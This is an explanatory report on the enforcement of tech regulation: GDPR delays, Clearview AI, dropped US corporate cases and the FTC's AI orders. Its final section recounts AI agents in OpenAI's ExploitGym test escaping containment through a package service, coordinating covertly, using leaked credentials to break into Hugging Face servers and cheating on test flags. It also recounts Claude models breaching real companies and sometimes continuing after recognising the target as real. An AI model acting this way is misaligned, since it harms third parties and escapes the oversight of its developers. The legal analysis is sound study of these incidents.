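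These delays do not seem to be favours to big technology companies, because Ireland's health service waited just as long. In October 2019 the regulator opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory, and it reached its decision in June 2026. Some newer inquiries have moved faster. One, into the health service's storage of paper records, took a little over two years.

The problem extends beyond Ireland. Austrian law sets a six-month limit for such cases, but in noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, the group's chairman, Max Schrems, says they often take three years or more, even over something as simple as an unlawful cookie banner. noyb files many of the complaints that regulators are slow to decide, so it has both first-hand experience and a stake in the argument.

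The group also produced the most widely quoted figure on GDPR fines. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* calculated from statistics that national regulators had reported to the European board that an average of 1.3% of their cases ended in a fine. noyb contrasted this with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in 2022, according to Decision Marketing's *Just 1.3% of GDPR investigations lead to fine*.

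The comparison with speeding is misleading because a speed camera issues a ticket only after recording an offence, whereas many privacy complaints turn out to be about something minor or something the law does not cover. The most common complaint in Ireland is that an organisation has not given someone a copy of their data, and most of these complaints grow out of a quarrel with an employer, a financial dispute or bad customer service. The 1.3% therefore doesn't mean that 98.7% of violations go unpunished. Nobody knows what share of them do, for the same reason that nobody knows the share for corporate crime in the United States.

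A better measure starts with cases in which regulators took formal action. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties counted 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases by late 2022 and found that 64% were reprimands, which carry no fine. Ireland issued seven final decisions in cross-border cases in 2025. It found no violation in two, issued reprimands in four, and fined only TikTok.

### The Irish regulator's defence

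Ireland's DPC has imposed more in fines than any other regulator in Europe. TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* reports, from a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, that large technology companies received nine of the ten largest GDPR fines. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it covers only fines that have become public and does not subtract every amount that courts later cut, but Ireland's lead is too large for these gaps to change its rank. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the regulator, when asked about the billions in unpaid fines, said most of the cases were before the courts.

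This answers the complaint about collection well, but the total is weaker evidence of how strict the regulator itself is, because other regulators forced it to impose some of the largest fines. It proposed the TikTok fine without that pressure, though, so its record since 2023 looks tougher than its early one.

The regulator also defends settling complaints amicably. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an agreement between the company and the person who complained. Someone who wants an old account deleted may well prefer a quick deletion to a ruling four years later. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected that, under the European board's guidelines, regulators should not settle this way when a company has offended repeatedly or many people are affected (Agence Europe, *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*). Both points are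 reasonable, since a settlement can satisfy one user while the company keeps treating millions of others the same way.

A lack of resources is a weaker excuse than it once was. The DPC had a budget of €29 million in 2025 and 295 staff by the end of the year. It is still small compared with the companies it supervises, and supervising them is only part of its work. It received more than 16,000 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024.

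Critics suspect that the Irish regulator is lenient because Ireland depends on these companies for jobs and tax. The fines go to the Irish treasury, so the state has some reason to want them, but losing a company's headquarters would cost it far more over time. There is no public evidence that the government told the regulator to be lenient. Political caution could explain the early draft decisions, but so could a new agency's fear of losing its first big cases in court.

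### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media and built a search engine that police can use to identify a stranger from a picture. It has no office in the EU, so the one-stop shop does not apply and any national regulator can act without waiting for Ireland.

Italy fined Clearview €20 million in March 2022, and Greece and France each imposed the same amount later that year. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order to delete French people's data. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Britain, which kept almost the same law after leaving the EU, fined it about £7.5 million in May 2022.

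These regulators moved much faster than Ireland usually does, but Clearview had no assets they could seize. The company says that it has no customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. American courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments, so the size of the maximum fine doesn't matter if a company keeps its money and managers out of European regulators' reach.

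Clearview fought the British fine in court. In October 2023 a tribunal accepted that Clearview's search engine helped customers monitor the behaviour of people in Britain, which can bring a foreign company under the law. But it cancelled the fine because those customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities British data-protection law does not cover. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed, holding that this exemption protects foreign states, not private companies that sell to them. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, after more than three years of dispute over whether Britain could fine Clearview.

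Later that month noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austrian law provides for up to a year in prison for some unlawful uses of data for profit. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, whereas a regulator can impose a fine without doing so. But prosecutors could threaten the managers themselves with prison, and the managers may want to travel to Europe even if Clearview never opens an office there. The complaint is only a request to investigate, and prosecutors can decline it.

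People in Illinois had more success with a private lawsuit under their state's biometric law. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people affected a 23% stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $52 million. American courts could do this because they had power over the company and its assets.

### What companies changed anyway

As in Taiwan, a law can change what companies do even if it produces few fines. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of them for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted for advertising suppliers, the category that regulators were scrutinising most. This suggests that a new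 law can change behaviour immediately, but that the change lasts only where companies expect regulators to check.

Regulators have also changed companies' conduct without fining them. In August 2024 the DPC went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data, and a month later it made the commitment permanent. TikTok has built data centres in Europe to keep users' information there, though political pressure over China gave it another reason to do so.

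Fines still seem to matter. In a noyb survey, 67.4% of data-protection professionals said that a fine against their own company would push its leaders to comply. Their predictions are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but few people are better placed to make them.

### The reform of cross-border cases

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. It will apply from April 2027 and will normally give the lead regulator 15 months to produce a draft decision, plus up to 12 more in complex cases. The lead regulator will have to share its view of the main issues with other regulators early, so they can object before it spends years on an investigation they consider too narrow. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints are admissible and when both sides can see the file and respond.

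The reform addresses real delays. The draft decision on TikTok took 41 months, and the new limit would have been 27 months at most. But Austria's regulator regularly misses the deadline it already has, and a deadline does not add investigators. The reform also leaves appeals to national courts, where almost all of Ireland's uncollected fine money is held up, and it does nothing to help collect fines from a company like Clearview.

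Which regulator enforces the law can matter more than the deadline it faces. In September 2025, France fined Google €325 million over unsolicited advertisements in Gmail and unlawful cookies, according to the EDPB's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails*. France used national rules that fall outside the one-stop shop, so it did not need Ireland to lead. The case took about three years from noyb's complaint, roughly half as long as Ireland's location case against Google. The two cases involved different conduct, so the comparison is only suggestive.

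The GDPR removed the legal obstacles that had protected Facebook in 2011, and penalties became much larger. They were still slow, because one small country's regulator and courts had to handle most of the biggest cases. A new statute is much more useful if legislators also decide who will enforce it, how that body will reach foreign companies, and what happens to a penalty during an appeal. The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission, rather than a company's home regulator, in charge of the largest AI models.

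## Federal cases dropped since 2025 and the FTC's reversal on AI companies

In the United States, a new president can change which companies face punishment without changing any law. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal agencies have dropped cases against about 200 companies, and the FTC has cancelled an order against an AI company. But under his predecessor, Joe Biden, convictions of companies had already fallen to their lowest level in three decades.

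### The long decline in corporate prosecutions

Federal courts sentenced 304 companies in fiscal 2000 and 80 in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. Claypool (2025) compiled the series for Public Citizen from official sentencing records and added deferred and non-prosecution agreements in *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024*. Fiscal years match presidential terms only roughly.

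| Fiscal years | President | Companies convicted | Agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | Clinton | 1,001 | 6 | 1,007 |
| 2001–2004 | Bush | 820 | 14 | 834 |
| 2005–2008 | Bush | 800 | 102 | 902 |
| 2009–2012 | Obama | 673 | 133 | 806 |
| 2013–2016 | Obama | 647 | 182 | 829 |
| 2017–2020 | Trump | 442 | 137 | 579 |
| 2021–2024 | Biden | 382 | 74 | 456 |

Convictions fell in every term after Clinton's. From 2001 to 2016, a growing number of agreements roughly made up for the decline, so prosecutors were mostly settling cases they would once have taken to court. Both numbers then fell, and the combined total dropped by 30% in Trump's first term and by another 21% under Biden, whose attorney general, Merrick Garland, had said in 2022 that the department's interest in corporate crime was "waxing again".

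Large companies receive most of the agreements. In 2023, 10 of the 14 companies that got one had at least 5,000 employees, while only about 12% of the companies that prosecutors took to court had at least 1,000, according to Common Dreams (2024), a progressive news site. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than the size of convicted companies alone, because prosecutors thought they had a case against both groups. But the figures don't compare companies that did the same thing, and a large company can more easily afford the internal investigation that earns credit for cooperation. Among technology companies, eBay got a deferred prosecution agreement in 2024 after employees harassed and intimidated a Boston couple who had criticised it online.

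White-collar prosecutions, which are mostly of individuals, followed a similar path. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, counted 10,269 in fiscal 1994 and 4,332 in fiscal 2024 (*Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention*, 2025). The number fell under George W. Bush, climbed back above 10,000 under Obama in 2011, and has mostly declined since Obama's second term. TRAC concluded that the changes did not strictly follow party lines.

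Claypool partly blames the decline on policies that reward companies for confessing, which Trump and Biden both expanded. The law firm Gibson Dunn, which defends companies, says corporate spending on compliance has led to fewer big investigations. Both have an interest in their own explanations, and without a measure of total corporate crime, nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to leniency.

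### Conflicting counts for 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Section* lists 110 organisations sentenced in fiscal 2025, up from 80. That fiscal year began in October 2024, more than three months before Trump's inauguration, and a sentence can come months or years after an investigation begins, so the increase mostly reflects work that Biden's prosecutors had started.

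The same data show that companies are rarely, if ever, convicted of hacking. None of the Commission's 26 named offence types is computer crime, so it might have classed a hacking conviction as fraud (25 of the 110) or as "other" (four).

Law firms that track settlements found a decline in calendar 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counted 74 guilty pleas, agreements and published declinations, down from 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. The money recovered fell from about $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion. Gibson Dunn did not consider the number a dramatic departure from earlier years and thought it was too early to judge the new policies. Paul Weiss also described a slowdown, but it counted only 34 outcomes in 2025 because the totals depend heavily on what each firm includes.

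The Department of Justice (2026) gave a more positive account, calling 2025 "record-setting" for its Fraud Section, the Washington unit that handles many of the largest white-collar cases. *2025 DOJ Fraud Section Year in Review* (Moss, Cloherty, McCullough and colleagues, 2026) reports that the section brought 15 corporate actions in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and convicted 235 people. It recovered over $1 billion from companies, less than half the 2024 figure but more than in 2023.

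Corporate actions by the Fraud Section rose from 13 to 15 because of a reorganisation. In 2025 the department broke up its Consumer Protection Branch and moved many of its prosecutors into the section, where they accounted for four of the actions. Without them, the total would have fallen to 11. Hinton and Huffman (2026), in *Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025*, also found that the mix of cases had changed. Half of the settled cases concerned health care or product safety, while bribery settlements, excluding declinations, fell from an average of five a year to one. They counted 51 financial-fraud cases in 2025 from the section and the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, the fewest in ten years and well below the average of 73. The number had been falling since 2022.

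Figures for 2026 are less complete. By July, 12 companies had pleaded guilty and at least six had signed deferred prosecution agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal count that Common Dreams (2026) reported. Twelve pleas in just over half a year is about the same rate as the 21 that Paul Weiss counted for 2025, and far below the average of 62 a year that Gibson Dunn found for 2022 to 2025. The Journal may have left out small companies, so we can't conclude from its count that pleas fell further.

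In 2026, prosecutors gave the Chinese technology company Alibaba a non-prosecution agreement and charged no individuals, even though they thought executives or managers had been involved in the wrongdoing. The Justice Department's leaders had said they would focus on employees rather than companies, and the June 2026 order on AI-assisted hacking has the same emphasis. The usual defence of sparing a company, that it helps prosecutors convict the people responsible, fails if they charge nobody.

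### Lost staff and abandoned investigations

Morales and Armstrong (2026) found in *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration* that the Justice Department closed 23,000 criminal investigations without charges in the first six months of Trump's second term. It dropped nearly 11,000 of them in February 2025, the most in any month since at least 2004. The previous record was just over 6,500, in September 2019. Over the same six months the department prosecuted 32,000 new immigration cases, almost three times as many as under Biden.

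Most of the 23,000 investigations did not involve large companies. Prosecutors routinely close weak cases, and a new administration may clear out old files. But the shift to immigration also took investigators away from corporate work. TRAC cited news reports that FBI field offices had told agents to spend about a third of their time on immigration, and that white-collar cases would have a lower priority for the rest of 2025.

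The Justice Department has also lost a quarter of its lawyers, according to Wiggins (2026, *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers*). Total prosecutions rose by 5.5% in 2025, but more than half concerned immigration, and white-collar prosecutions were at their lowest in at least four decades.

The Fraud Section itself grew to a record 200 lawyers, so the losses were uneven. Its foreign-bribery unit shrank from 32 prosecutors to 22. Its market-fraud unit grew to 55, but 25 of those were consumer-fraud specialists from the disbanded branch, which left 30 for the unit's traditional work. Hinton and Huffman count 45 before the change, while Moss and colleagues count 35. The department also closed its National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team.

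These losses will outlast the policy behind them, because a future attorney general could change the priorities in a day, but a complex corporate case takes years and needs people who know how to build one. The next administration may be able to revive some closed investigations, since most federal crimes have a five-year time limit and a presidential term lasts four years. That will depend partly on whether anyone preserved the evidence.

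### Technology companies whose cases ended

Public Citizen, a progressive advocacy group according to Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026), keeps the most detailed public list of dropped cases. Its researchers search government records, court papers, companies' financial filings and news reports for investigations, lawsuits and other measures that Trump inherited from Biden, then record what happened to each.

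In August 2025, Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement* identified 142 federal actions against 104 technology companies at the start of Trump's term. Agencies had since withdrawn 38 and halted nine, a third of the total.

Most of the 47 cases did not concern the kinds of conduct that made Uber, Meta and Amazon notorious. Cryptocurrency companies accounted for 23, many of which concerned whether a company should have registered with the securities regulator, the SEC. Another 11 involved financial-technology firms, mostly in cases at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lending and payments. That leaves about a dozen, and two merger cases are listed twice, once under each company. The rest included investigations of unpaid wages, alleged discrimination in hiring and foreign bribery.

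None of the 47 involved a company accused of breaking into computers. The closest was a decision to lift sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that North Korean hackers had allegedly used to launder more than $455 million. The list therefore offers no evidence that Trump's officials spared a technology company from a hacking charge, and Biden's officials had apparently left no such charges to drop.

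Several of the financial cases did concern deceived consumers. The CFPB had sued ACTIVE Network, which takes registrations for road races, for allegedly tricking people into joining a discount club with an annual fee. The CFPB froze all its investigations and lawsuits on 3 February 2025 and dropped the case later that year. Also in 2025, the FTC obtained $2.5 billion from Amazon over Prime. The alleged conduct was similar and both agencies answered to the same president, so the outcome depended heavily on which agency had the case.

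In Public Citizen's updated count for all industries, *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, Claypool (2026) found that agencies had cancelled or frozen 159 actions against 166 companies by January 2026. The Justice Department accounted for 53, the CFPB for 45, the SEC for 30 and the FTC for 11. The count was already 165 companies the previous August, so most of the cancellations came in the first months of the term. By October 2026 agencies had cancelled actions against 205 companies, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* (2026).

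The January report also estimated that at least 18 companies had avoided $3.1 billion in penalties, but two cases make up almost four-fifths of that. The SEC under Biden had sought $1.95 billion from the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and under Trump it settled for $125 million. Trump also pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, before he had to pay defrauded investors the roughly $660 million that prosecutors wanted. The SEC might not have won the full $1.95 billion in court, so Ripple may have saved less than the estimate assumes.

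Public Citizen acknowledges that its list is incomplete, that an investigation doesn't prove an offence, and that another administration might not have pursued every case. The list also covers only cases that passed from Biden to Trump, so it can't show how many cases Biden dropped in 2021 or how many a new president typically drops. Paul Weiss notes that new administrations commonly change enforcement priorities. One action in three is a lot, but nobody has counted earlier transitions in the same way.

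As of August 2025, agencies were also still pursuing about two-thirds of the technology cases. Besides the Prime case, the FTC continued its monopoly suits against Amazon and Meta. The Justice Department continued its monopoly suits against Apple and Google, though it stopped asking a court to make Google sell its AI businesses.

### Donations and dropped cases

Public Citizen found that companies whose cases ended have given or pledged $210.5 million to MAGA Inc. and other fundraising groups that support Trump, according to Common Dreams' *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned SuperPAC* (2026). In the January report, a third of the listed companies had some tie to the administration, such as a donation to the inauguration or a lobbyist close to the president.

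These facts don't show that donations caused agencies to drop cases. The other two-thirds of the companies had no tie that Public Citizen could find. To test whether donors did better, researchers would need to know how many companies whose cases continued had also donated, which Public Citizen did not publish. Amazon gave $1 million to the inauguration and still paid the largest penalty of its kind in the FTC's history.

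Policy explains many of the decisions at least as well. In April 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would stop pursuing cryptocurrency platforms for what their users did. Agencies dropped cases against many crypto companies, including some with no listed tie to Trump, such as Immutable and Horizen Labs. The department also dropped a lawsuit accusing Elon Musk's SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. Musk had spent more than $290 million to help elect Trump, but an administration so opposed to immigration might have dropped the case anyway.

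A general policy can still be a favour, because a donor gains as much from a rule that spares the whole industry as from a private deal. Cryptocurrency executives donated heavily during the 2024 campaign and wanted this change. But voters could see what Trump was promising the industry before they elected him. Proving a corrupt exchange would require evidence about particular decisions, such as messages or testimony, and not just a list of donors.

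### Presidential control over the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to be less affected by elections than the Justice Department. It has up to five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The FTC Act lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld that limit.

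Trump has largely ended this independence in practice. In February 2025 he ordered agencies such as the FTC to submit their important regulations to the White House and to follow the president's interpretation of the law. The next month he fired both Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without accusing either of misconduct. Slaughter had dissented from the 2019 Facebook settlement. She sued, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while it considered the case.

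Public Citizen concludes that investigations will not go ahead if Trump wants to stop them. He probably has that power, since he can replace anyone who refuses. But the FTC accounted for only 11 of the 159 cancelled or frozen actions, and it won its biggest consumer case during this period. The FTC's treatment of AI companies shows more clearly what changed, because the commissioners published their reasons.

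### Rite Aid and the 2024 sweep

The FTC's best-known early AI case was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used the technology rather than developing it. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow customers, search them or call the police. In one store, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

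The agency called this unfair under Section 5. Customers could not avoid an injury from a system they did not know about, and Rite Aid had failed to test its accuracy, control the quality of the photographs or train staff properly. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and the software it had built from them. It paid no penalty. The three commissioners voted unanimously, but all were Democrats because both Republican seats were empty.

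In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Its two Republican members, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported four of them. One of those four was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The other three were against businesses that allegedly promised customers large incomes from online shops run with the help of AI.

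These four cases needed no new legal theory. A company that lies about an AI product deceives its customers just as one that lies about a vitamin pill does, and commissioners of both parties agreed on that.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

The commission split three to two on the fifth case. Rytr sold an AI writing tool with dozens of uses, including writing customer reviews. A subscriber could enter a few words and get a detailed review with specifics the subscriber had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. It did not allege that Rytr had posted any reviews itself or lied to its customers.

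The Democratic majority argued that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive, which can itself violate Section 5. It also argued that the review feature was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use and was likely to fill the market with fake reviews, harming shoppers and honest sellers. Rytr accepted an order that banned it from selling any service for generating reviews, but it paid no money and did not admit wrongdoing. The order became final in December 2024.

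Ferguson and Holyoak objected that the FTC had not identified any published fake reviews. They argued that the feature was not deceptive in itself, because an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft and correct the details. Ferguson warned that punishing a developer because someone might misuse its product would threaten AI in general, since nearly any general-purpose tool can help a fraudster.

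The dissenters were right that there was little evidence of harm. The FTC could have tried to trace some of the reviews to shopping sites before it brought the case. But the dissenters were less persuasive about honest uses. Nobody has tens of thousands of genuine experiences to review, and Rytr could see how much each subscriber was producing. A narrower order, such as a limit on the number of reviews per subscriber, might have dealt with the abuse and kept the tool available to honest customers.

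In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden for legal theories that would unduly burden AI innovation. It also told the agency to review its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel them. According to the law firm Skadden, many people saw the plan as a complete victory for opponents of AI regulation and enforcement.

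The FTC set aside the Rytr order that December, with Ferguson now its chairman and only Republicans left on the commission. It cited the Action Plan and held that the original complaint had not alleged a violation of Section 5. Repeating much of the 2024 dissent, the commissioners said the complaint had shown no likely injury to consumers, had ignored the tool's benefits, and had not alleged that Rytr knew of or intended any deception.

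Ferguson might well have cancelled the order without any instruction from the White House, because he had reached the same conclusion fifteen months earlier, when Biden was still president. The normal change of majority after an election could have been enough to end it. The Action Plan matters more for other orders and investigations, where the commissioners had not already made up their minds.

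The reversal has a narrow legal effect. Section 5 is unchanged, and a later majority could bring a similar case against another company. People who buy or post fake reviews still risk penalties under a rule the FTC adopted in 2024. But a developer whose customers misuse its product now has much less to fear from the FTC, at least while this majority lasts.

### The FTC's current approach to AI companies

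Ferguson's FTC has kept bringing the kind of case that both parties supported in 2024. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in tests. That August it sued Air AI, which sold software for automated sales calls, over allegedly false promises about earnings and refunds. Both were small companies accused of exaggerating what their products could do.

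The FTC has mainly asked the largest developers for information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. Such an order can lead to a lawsuit but does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Public Citizen's August 2025 report listed OpenAI as under FTC investigation over its data collection and false information about people. That investigation began in 2023, under Biden.

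A White House executive order of December 2025 seeks to override most state AI laws, though Skadden notes that it exempts child-safety protections. The order gave the FTC until March 2026 to issue a policy statement explaining when state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under that theory, an AI company could use Section 5 as a defence against a state regulator.

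## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: whether federal hacking law reaches the company

Public Citizen's 2025 list of dropped technology cases contained no accusation of hacking. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents, programs built on a language model that can carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a closed test in July and spent several days attacking Hugging Face's systems. Federal prosecutors have announced no charges. They may be showing leniency, or the hacking statute may not cover a break-in that nobody at OpenAI wanted.

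### The break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack flawed software. In each task, the agent must break into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It gave the agents no direct internet access, only an internal service that supplied software packages.

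Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks began using the package service to leave each other messages, and from 8 July they also used it to reach the internet. They then looked on Hugging Face for material about the test.

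OpenAI described the rest in a technical report that August. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. From 11 to 13 July, agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its servers. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and downloaded four private collections of code. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test.

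OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records.

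The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they expected a second check that would catch them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken over part of its research network. The next day it connected them to the Hugging Face attack, and on 21 July it told the public. By this account, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

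OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the attack, however:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to communicate and to probe the internal network. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
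- On 5 July staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- On 7 July OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. It concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

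### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to a break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Anthropic's Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated to April.

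Claude's task in the tests was to break into the computers of fictional companies, and it was told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. When Claude reached real companies, it generally treated them as part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, the model Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the model carried on. In another incident, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A third model broke into a company's application and stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

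### The case for a charge

On 3 August Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". One important difference is that Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI set its agents to attack targets inside a test.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued more forcefully for liability at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Johnson quotes him as saying that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". An article from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, similarly argued that a human who did the same thing would have committed a felony.

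They are right that a human employee who broke into Hugging Face to do better on an internal test would be guilty. OpenAI could be guilty too, even if it had forbidden the break-in. But when Ohm substitutes an employee for the agents, he adds the one thing the real case lacks, a person who meant to get in. His argument shows that the law treats two similar intrusions very differently, but not that the current statute covers both.

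Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today". In *AI Gone Rogue*, three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr disagree, arguing that a company may have been reckless if it removed a powerful model's safeguards and ran it with a connection to outside networks (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Taking the parts of the offence separately helps to decide who is right.

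### Who accessed the computers

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. A court cannot convict a language model, but a person can access a computer through a program, as Morris did when his worm entered machines he had not individually chosen.

A recent civil case suggests the same could be true of AI agents. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the software developer Laurie Voss describes Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, whose agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts on their behalf. In March 2026 Amazon won an injunction on the ground that a customer's permission is not Amazon's permission, but an appeals court put the injunction on hold. A court could therefore find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face through its agents, although Perplexity had sent its agent to Amazon deliberately.

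Two other parts of the offence are easy to prove. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the agents obtained information, including private code.

### Whether anyone intended the access

The legal news site Above the Law argues, in *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, that the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face on purpose, and that purpose is what matters under the statute. The agents' records support the claim that they acted on purpose. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent's reasoning described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", then returned to finding a solution. A similar note written by an employee would help a prosecutor prove intent.

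That purpose is hard to attribute to OpenAI. Courts hold a company responsible for the intentions of its agents, but in law an agent is a person or firm that acts on someone else's behalf, and an "AI agent" is software. Voss cites Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who points out that models are neither people nor employees, so the rule that makes employers liable for their staff doesn't apply.

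Daniel Gervais and John Nay would change this. In a Stanford paper, *The Phantom Agent*, they argue that legal intent has never been a literal description of someone's mental state. Courts infer it from behaviour and assign it to companies, which have no minds, so on this view they could also attribute an AI system's apparent purposes to the people behind it. This is a reasonable proposal for future law, but a criminal trial is a poor place to test it, because judges usually resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

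Under an older rule, people are responsible for crimes they commit through someone or something that cannot be guilty. A man who orders his dog to attack a neighbour is responsible for the attack because he wanted it to happen. But nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

Prosecutors probably could not rely instead on OpenAI's intention that the agents should break into *something*. That intention was lawful, because OpenAI had every right to attack the targets in its own test. Anthropic's case shows the problem even more clearly. Its staff told Claude to break into computers and set no limits on where it could look, which sounds a lot like releasing a worm. But they thought that only fictional companies were within reach, and someone who makes that mistake has not intentionally entered a real company's system.

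British law has the same problem. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act also requires an intention to obtain unauthorised access, as the London law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026).

### Whether recklessness is enough

Cohen and her colleagues rely mainly on § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that OpenAI was reckless in deciding to run the test with its safeguards off.

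They have considerable evidence. Voss points to a paper on ExploitGym that researchers from OpenAI and other institutions published in May 2026. In its experiments, the model GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had obtained the other 90 through flaws it was not supposed to use. When the researchers turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked 88.2% of the runs before the model took any action. OpenAI therefore knew that its models did not always keep to the assigned method, and that its filters would largely have prevented the attacks. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this.

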